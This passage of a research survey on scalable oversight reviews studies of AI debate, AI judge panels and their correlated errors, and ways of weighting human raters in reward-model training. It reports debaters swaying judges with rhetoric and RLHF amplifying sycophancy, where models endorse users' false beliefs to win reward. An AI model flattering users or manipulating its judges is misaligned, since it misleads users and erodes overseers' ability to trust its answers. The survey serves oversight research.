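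People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and neither group was more accurate than the model on its own. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. But this finding was exploratory, and the same readers' stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

Recchia and colleagues then tried to copy each person's method. They showed GPT-3.5 one of the person's conversations, told it to imitate the questioning strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions. They offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose example raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten points, but nobody earned it. One person's example came close, with 84.9% accuracy, but with 192 people, one such result could be due to chance.

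Simple tests did not reliably pick out the good judges either. Numeracy correlated with accuracy at 0.25 and syllogistic reasoning at 0.15. Each person answered only four questions, so accuracy scores were very noisy and the true relationships may be stronger. Telling people about the bonus had no significant effect, though the bonus rewarded a method that a model could imitate rather than simply getting the answers right.

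A second experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) produced a much longer record for each judge, with 106 people answering 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these did not improve their overall accuracy.

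Judges averaged 74% accuracy without the suggestions and 73% with them, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of four to six percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points on 48 equally difficult questions. A more sensitive analysis of the judges' stated probabilities found modest differences between people, but questions varied about three times as much as judges did. Experience in law, medicine or constructed languages did not significantly predict who would do well.

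The judges may have been so alike because they deferred to the AI. Judges who always accepted GPT-4's answer would all have scored 75% and made the same mistakes. People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research even when it was wrong, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Showing judges an AI's answer first can therefore create a biased majority among people who would otherwise have made different errors.

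### Rhetoric and the judges who notice it

Debaters can also influence judges without offering better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or an anchor, meaning an early point designed to dominate later judgements.

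These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any one technique. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. Training a debater would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way, but over far more attempts.

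The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. The 88 may have been an accurate minority who noticed the rhetoric and discounted it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased.

Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. An organiser could look for judges with this habit or instruct judges to adopt it. The habit might matter less outside these four stories. Each person judged only one debate, so it is unknown whether the same people would do well again.

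Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order looks like a bigger problem than the rhetoric, but it was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier.

### Weak AI judges and stronger critics

AI judges are easier to test because an organiser can give them hundreds of cases with known answers. Elasky and colleagues asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend a position it had not chosen.

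The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic, where macro-F1 is a score that weights recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones equally. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
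| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges often just summarised the critic's objection.

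In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one case in which a critic's correct objection persuaded the judge and another in which it did not. In the first, a program was supposed to build a tree with n points and a required total, but it accepted totals that were impossibly low. The critic said the smallest possible total was 2n − 1. The judge worked this out again using three points and a total of three, found that the minimum was five, and rejected the program it would otherwise have approved. In the second, a critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was zero, but the judge dismissed the warning because of a special case that did not exist in the code.

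The authors describe their results as evidence of a capability threshold for judges, which fits the 2019 conjecture. The threshold is not simply one of skill at the task, because the judges that benefited on the logic puzzles could solve only 13% and 29% of them alone, while the two that did not benefit could solve more than half of their coding problems. This comparison is rough because the puzzles were much harder, and five pairs of models are too few to locate a threshold.

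Good AI judges were identifiable, which is useful for an organiser. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing a small sample of problems with known answers, to see whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The critic's first message provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But all the problems had checkable answers, and the experiment did not train any debaters on the verdicts. A critic trained to win verdicts might make objections that are harder to check.

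### Resolving disagreements before the judge decides

Debaters could instead try to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. When collaborating, the models looked for exactly where they differed and could adopt each other's answers. A weaker model then gave the final verdict.

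The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 49.2% after debate. Debate here made it harder for a weak judge to recognise the accurate model.

Collaboration mostly worked by letting the two models, rather than the judge, settle the answer. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge rejected their shared answer only twice in 607 cases. This is a form of persuasion before votes are counted, and as in juries, it can lead to the wrong answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and more than a third of all its moves were from the right answer to the wrong one.

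The stronger model in each pair had been correct about 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so always accepting its answer would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution. But an organiser would need a record of past accuracy to know which model was stronger. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that both models were trying to find the truth, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them is not.

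Their results give the threshold conjecture some further support. With one pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points better for stronger ones.

### A market in the judge's opinion

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different use of the market idea in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will believe about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the trader, looks for the argument that will move the judge furthest from that prediction. The two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The organiser then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

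Suppose the market maker estimates an 80% chance that the judge will approve the flattering answer. The trader points out an error, and the estimate falls to 30%. Like an arbitrageur, the trader earns a reward for the 50-point correction, and the market maker learns to start nearer 30% next time.

The "price", however, predicts the judge's eventual belief, not the truth. If the judge likes flattery too much to care about the error, the argument changes nothing and 80% remains the right prediction. With the 100 raters as judges, an argument that persuaded 40% of the eighty would raise support for the correct answer to about 50%. The market maker would then give the correct answer only a roughly even chance.

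Readers of the proposal made the same objection, that a belief can stop changing without being correct. A belief may also never settle if the trader can always find another argument that moves the judge. One reader thought the method demands more of judges than debate does, because a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while here the judge has to reach the right conclusion from whatever arguments the trader provides.

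Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version of AI debate without a human judge. A single AI model gave an answer with a probability, argued against that answer, and then revised it, for up to ten rounds. They compared the final answers with the first ones for 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

Models in the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy on average, depending on the question set. Those in the GPT and Llama families mostly gained less, and on questions about justice they lost about a point. Two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, became less accurate on four of the five sets. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most, perhaps because they were good enough to follow an objection and had more errors to correct.

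These gains show that some models can improve their answers by arguing with themselves. The experiment does not test Hubinger's main idea, because the model was predicting its own beliefs. It also assumed that both roles would act in good faith, although the trader was instructed to change the prediction as much as possible, whether or not that made it more accurate.

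## Measurements of panels of AI judges

An organiser can also combine separate verdicts from several models without a debate, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes and that a majority vote removes them. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents an evaluation toolkit that uses a mixed panel by default. The paper cites a 2024 study in which a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single leading model at as little as a seventh of the cost. The toolkit also flags outlying judges as "rogue", which is risky when the outlier may be right.

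Voting evens out some differences between judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini was the strictest and disagreed with Claude on 22% of verdicts, but the majority vote kept one model's strictness from deciding the score. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared panels of up to five models and found that average bias fell as judges were added. The second judge reduced it the most and judges after the third reduced it little, as one would expect if the judges share most of the remaining bias.

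### Nine judges and their shared mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, between two AI answers. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same error rates that erred independently on items of similar difficulty.

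| Dataset | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel scored 7 to 22 points below a panel with independent errors, and the best single judge matched or beat the real panel in every case. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Drawing judges from different developers barely helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

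For the first three datasets, the "correct" answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators chose, so a model that noticed something most annotators missed would be marked wrong. In 22 of the 51 items that the whole panel got wrong, no answer had majority support among the annotators, so some of these apparent shared errors are answers to disputed questions. But disputed questions cannot fully explain the correlation between the models' errors, because errors were at least as correlated on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

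Asking one model several times adds even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated that errors in repeated votes were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

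Using more accurate models as judges may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

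### Weighting the judges or choosing one

Kohli tried to combine the votes better, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere.

However, the second result is a weak test of weighting. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64 to 72%, so if the weights were proportional to accuracy, the best judge counted about 11% more than the worst. Weights that close together can break a tie but cannot overturn even a one-vote lead. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine votes cannot tie, the weighted vote scored exactly the same as the unweighted vote. Log-odds weighting would have given the best judge on MNLI over 50% more weight than the worst.

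Giving all the weight to the best judge would have recovered between a third and almost half of the shortfall on three of the four datasets. But finding that judge would require check questions from the right kind of task, because the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern among 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure would then be weak support for the paper's interpretation of it as a sign of collective knowledge.

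### Adding people to the panel

People make more varied mistakes than models do. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators supplied 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, while the nine models supplied 2.2 to 2.5.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested whether this variety could make up for people's lower accuracy. People and models judged whether news headlines were genuine. In some headlines, the researchers had swapped the group concerned, for example by replacing "men" with "women". The researchers measured how similar judges' errors were on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the maximum). The average was 0.39 among people and 0.86 among models.

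A majority vote raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61% and the models' from 61% to 65%. Averaging the models' answers also made some shared biases clearer. Only a minority of models showed a significant gender bias, but the average across all the models did, because averaging removes random error but not shared bias.

Mixed groups did best when the weights depended on the kind of headline, so that a judge could count for a lot on one topic and little on another. These weights reduced bias in groups of only models but did not eliminate it. In groups that included people, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. Learning the weights requires headlines with known answers.

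### When a few objections should be enough

If most judges approve too readily, an organiser can let a few dissenters block an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on comments that AI models had written about 366 faulty student programs. Experts spent about 200 hours adding to the human labels, and 14 models then judged the comments. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones.

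The "minority veto" rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so out of 1,000 comments the veto would correctly reject about 23 and wrongly reject about 42. It would therefore be more useful for choosing which comments an expert should check than for deciding which ones to reject.

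Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so the rule still needs some known answers. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more valid comments. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so even a single-vote veto would catch at most about three-quarters of them, and it could reject up to 42% of the valid ones.

A veto can also fail when the accurate judges are a stable group. In the batch described earlier, eighty raters are right on 80% of ordinary questions but no flattering ones, while the other twenty are right on 90% of both. A wrong but flattering answer draws about 18 objections, all from the twenty. A correct answer to an ordinary question also draws about 18, of which 16 come from the eighty. Because the totals are about the same, the two cases can be reliably told apart by who objected but not by how many did.

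Adding a different kind of evidence to a panel may help more than adding another opinion. The blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes* describes an August 2026 paper by Yang Shu that added an outside check, such as running a program's tests, to a panel of models. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points where the panel was split and did not rise elsewhere. This makes sense if the check counts as one more vote, since one vote can only change a close result. To correct a panel that agrees on a wrong answer, the check would need to be able to veto that answer.

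### Correcting a failure rate

Sometimes an organiser only needs to know how often a model fails, not which of its answers are wrong. Biased judges can then be useful if the size of their bias is known. Suppose the true failure rate is θ, and a judge flags a share h of the failures and a share f of the good answers. The share of all answers it flags is

θh + (1 − θ)f.

If h is 25%, f is 4% and the judge flags 6% of answers, the failure rate θ is (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.25 − 0.04), or about 9.5%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If f were 5%, the same 6% would imply a failure rate of 5%.

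*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the values that h and f can take. People label a small sample, which gives a plausible range for each rate. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 4 of 100 good answers, the range for f is about 2.6 to 7.4%. The method then keeps h and f within their ranges and finds the values of θ, h and f that make the human labels and a much larger set of AI verdicts most probable.

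In tests on toxic comments and unsafe AI answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Estimating the rates separately for the judge's more and less confident verdicts reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. Setting the limits wrongly, however, introduces a bias that adding data does not remove. When failures are rare, a mistake about f distorts the estimate most.

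Jain and colleagues applied a similar correction to all 14 of their judges at once. Without human labels, their estimate of the share of valid comments was off by as much as 15.8 points. With human labels on feedback written by five of the models, the largest error on the sixth model's feedback averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto.

These corrections apply to averages. They could show that a model flatters users too often, but not which answers are flattering, so they cannot directly supply a reward for each answer in training. As with check questions, the human labels must come from people who can spot the problem.

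### Weights from mutual ratings

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, derive weights from models' ratings of one another without any human labels. Models answer a set of prompts, and each then compares pairs of answers against a written list of values, such as kindness. From these comparisons, the method calculates T_ij, the share of its trust that judge i gives to model j. The shares given by each judge add up to 1. Model j's score is

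t_j = Σ t_i T_ij, summed over all judges i.

A model's score is also its weight as a judge, so the method assumes that models whose behaviour better fits the listed values are also better at judging others by them. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be true of speaking plainly.

The scores depend on the prevailing view among the models. Suppose four models favour flattery and a fifth does not. Each of the four gives 24% of its trust to itself, 24% to each of the other three and 4% to the fifth. The fifth gives itself 60% and each of the others 10%. A simple average would give the fifth model a score of 15%. Mutual weighting gives it 9%, because the ratings from the models that rate it poorly get more weight.

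When most models judge well, the same process can work. Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to difficult science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. On the kindness test, adding two Claude models to a group of four others lowered one model's rating from 1501 to 1478 and changed the other three by no more than ten points. The scores were fairly stable under these small changes in membership, but this did not test a group in which most models share a bias.

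### Models that discuss before they decide

An accurate model could persuade the others before they vote. Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttals on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. When the smallest Qwen3 model was paired with a much stronger model, their final decisions were 29 to 32 percentage points more accurate than their first-round decisions. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of top models, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

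The stronger judge seems to have supplied most of the improvement. A somewhat larger Qwen3 model reached 89.7% when paired with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so discussion was no better than asking GLM-5.1 alone. The software also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first answer, so part of the gain may come from replies that became readable later. Yang and colleagues did not keep the records needed to check this and treat the result as only suggestive.

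A pair has no minority, so these figures do not show how often one accurate model would convert several others. Some evidence suggests that discussion can reduce a group's bias. Abels and Lenaerts cite a 2024 experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which models playing political partisans reached more accurate beliefs after deliberating. But models may also give in too easily, as GPT-4o often did in the collaboration experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Recording each model's verdict before the discussion would at least preserve the minority's original view.

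### Making one agent responsible

An AI agent may also see a problem and leave it for others to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, with each team's agents all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit, but it was impossible to do both.

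Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for two older or smaller models. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column gives the share of the gain that was associated with agents testing the finished program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

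| Change | Gain in cases caught | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The document set out safety requirements for everyone. Group chat partly helped two of the models, but its average gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety.

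The lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so it was no more capable, but it had a reason to look at the whole system and the authority to act. An organiser may therefore get more out of an accurate minority by giving someone a duty to investigate, even without knowing who judges best. On a second task, building a news recommender, the lead and the document each helped inconsistently, but together they brought most models close to the single agent's result.

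Catching more cases meant treating more patients at higher cost, so the score reflects both competence and a choice between two goals. The percentages also make the explanation based on responsibility look more certain than it is. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each program had performed, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

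### When no judge may be accurate

On some questions, every available judge is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. Newer models would probably do better, but the share of such questions may be much higher when models judge research that nobody has carried out yet.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B approved all of the sound proposals but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. Some of its misses under the standard prompt therefore came from a tendency to approve, which an organiser can change without finding a better judge.

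In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

With 92 pairs, a judge guessing at random will often score five points above or below 50%. The best of several such judges could easily reach 60%, and a score below 50% doesn't justify reversing a model's verdicts. If 60% reflects real ability, a majority vote of 13 independent judges at that level would match the human figure, but the AI panels measured so far have had far fewer than 13 effective votes.

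Finding a better judge among them would also take a lot of expert work. An organiser would need about 270 labelled pairs to distinguish a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, with a 5% risk of error either way. The labels would be less certain than the answers to ordinary check questions, since people match them only about three-quarters of the time.

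## Weighted human ratings in model training and in Community Notes

A panel judges only the answers it sees, but developers also need scores for answers that nobody has judged. They get these by fitting a reward model to a large pool of human ratings. Whether an accurate minority of raters affects the trained AI model then depends on how the fitting combines ratings from different people.

### How standard training counts raters

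Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the sum of these losses. The sum has one term per comparison and does not include the rater's identity.

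If a share p of the comparisons favours the right answer, the sum is smallest when the right answer's reward exceeds the wrong one's by ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that 70% of the comparisons come from raters who choose the wrong answer 80% of the time, and 30% come from raters who are right 90% of the time. The share that favours the right answer is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41.

The wrong answer therefore gets the higher reward, by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36.

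If each accurate rater's comparison counts w times, support for the right answer becomes 0.14 + 0.27w and support for the wrong one becomes 0.56 + 0.03w. The right answer leads once w exceeds 0.42/0.24 = 1.75, which is also the break-even weight for a vote between these two groups. A real reward model generalises between questions, so good judgement on ordinary questions may offset some of the error, but a bias toward flattery on a few questions may also spread to others.

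### How training turns a slight lean into a consistent choice

A gap of 0.36 sounds harmless, since it means that people disagree 59 to 41. But developers then train the AI model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that with two possible answers, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to

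(its original probability) × (the share of raters who prefer it)^(1/β).

They report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%.

The table applies the formula to the 70–30 example, with β = 0.1 and a model that originally gives the two answers equally often.

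| Weight of each accurate rater's comparison | Weighted support for the right answer | Chance that the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 72% |
| 3 | 59% | 98% |

If all comparisons counted equally, even a model that gave the right answer 90% of the time before training would give the wrong one 81% of the time afterwards. But a weight only moderately above the break-even point is enough to reverse this. These figures describe a theoretical optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

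Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can make the model's answers reflect the range of raters' preferences. In the example, a model that matched those preferences exactly would give the minority's correct answer 41% of the time instead of 3%, but it would still be wrong more often than right. They also point out that sharpening preferences can be useful when raters disagree only because of random error, since it removes noise much as a majority vote does.

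In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether a bias in the rewards predicts the effect of optimising for them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

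They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the mistake less often on most prompts, but more often on the large minority where the rewards favoured endorsing it. The experiment started from already trained reward models, so it can't show how much of that preference came from biased raters and how much from reward models that failed to recognise a correct answer.

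Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, without changing the raters' weights. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. A developer would not need to know which raters are accurate, but would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works, but they did not test it on a trained model. They also conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake behind the question. If so, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier to train on than ratings from people who did not write the prompt.

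### Weighting raters by agreement

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first estimated each rater's reliability from agreement with other raters, using a version of the Dawid-Skene method that allows ties. They then gave more weight to comparisons on which the reliable raters agreed more. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison counts about 1.7 times as much as one split three to two.

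The tests used two datasets, MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and part of HelpSteer2, which has 11,824. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained with three standard methods, each with and without the new weights, and compared by how often they beat older versions of GPT-4. With the smallest change to standard practice, the Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on MultiPref was for the Qwen model on a different benchmark, from 69.1% to 85.4%, while a few results became slightly worse.

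Removing the reliability estimates lowered the Llama model's result from 46.6% to 42.5%, which was worse than with ordinary training. Part of the estimates' benefit may have come from leaving out doubtful cases. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties and dropped them from training, while a simple average classed 12% as ties.

None of this tests the method against a majority with a shared bias. A win rate measures which answers an evaluator prefers, and the evaluator may also like flattery. The method measures reliability by agreement, so comparisons on which everyone made the same mistake would get the highest weight. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. The method still helped there, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on knowing who is accurate.

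### Weighting comparisons by a trusted set

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used one to find the comparisons that make a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted judgements. The influence of comparison i is

−∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ,

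where ∇ℓᵢ describes how the loss on that comparison changes with the model's parameters, ∇L does the same for the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the error on the trusted set.

In the 70–30 example, if the trusted set favoured the right answer, every comparison that also favoured it would get a negative value, which marks it as helpful, however outnumbered those comparisons were. The method therefore doesn't treat consistency or popularity as evidence of accuracy, but it depends on the people who provide the trusted judgements.

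Min and colleagues tested it with two simulated raters. The expert, Alice, labelled 432 pairs of answers, and the non-expert, Bob, labelled 8,218. Both used the same human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, identified which labels most helped or harmed its predictions of Alice's choices, and used those labels to adjust Bob's weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for an accurate adjustment, while two simpler methods made Bob's labelling worse.

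This is fairly close to a test against a shared bias, since every training label came from the same mistaken strategy. But Bob was a formula that automatically accepted every correction. Real raters may also disagree with an expert about whether an answer is correct, and the experiment did not allow for that.

In a separate experiment, the researchers altered 4.2% of 15,000 labels to favour sycophantic answers and tried to find them with 171 trusted comparisons. Their method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one 71% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. Because the biased labels were a small minority, this result is only weak evidence about correcting a biased majority. But real datasets do contain many errors. The researchers also used a trusted set that favoured concise answers to find the 100 most suspicious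 labels in the unaltered data. People who reviewed these labels judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

### Weighting raters by consistency

Some raters contradict themselves. In one dataset, a person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use such cases to argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference. They propose excluding or giving less weight to ratings from people who have no stable opinion, and rewriting questions whose wording determines the answer.

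In a dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. This may partly be because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

A consistency filter would keep all eighty raters if they always chose the flattering answer, and it might remove some of the twenty, who occasionally make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people who misread the rating criteria the same way every time will pass their tests. The researchers had no right answers to compare the ratings with, and they leave open whether the filter improves a reward model.

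*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a more direct way to measure the accuracy of anonymous users, to whom a developer cannot easily give check questions. The developer shows users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. Each comparison is in effect a check question with a rather noisy answer key. This weighting would help against flattery only if the better model also flattered less. Otherwise, users who like flattery could earn the higher weights.

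### Choosing who rates what

A developer can also change a rater's influence by choosing which answers that person sees, without changing any weights. In the 70–30 example, the pooled ratings favour the right answer once the accurate raters provide 43% of the comparisons on flattering questions. A developer could reach that share by sending those raters more of these questions and fewer ordinary ones.

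The same power allows manipulation. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated this with real judgements of AI safety from 104 people. Each person judged three answers, and each answer got three judgements. The researchers used people's past judgements to assign each answer to raters who were likely to call it unsafe. In one set of answers, the model trained on these judgements flagged 72.4% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.6% when the assignment ignored past judgements. In another set, the figure rose only from 0% to 5%.

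Every judgement was honest, and the workloads and gender balance stayed the same, so an audit of how much each person contributed would have found nothing wrong. In a similar experiment with videos of road hazards, setting some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced how much an organiser could steer the outcome. An organiser who sends hard questions to accurate raters would have to give up part of that protection.

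### Raters who misreport

Raters who care how the model turns out may gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, restated here in terms of detail and warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so training favours A.

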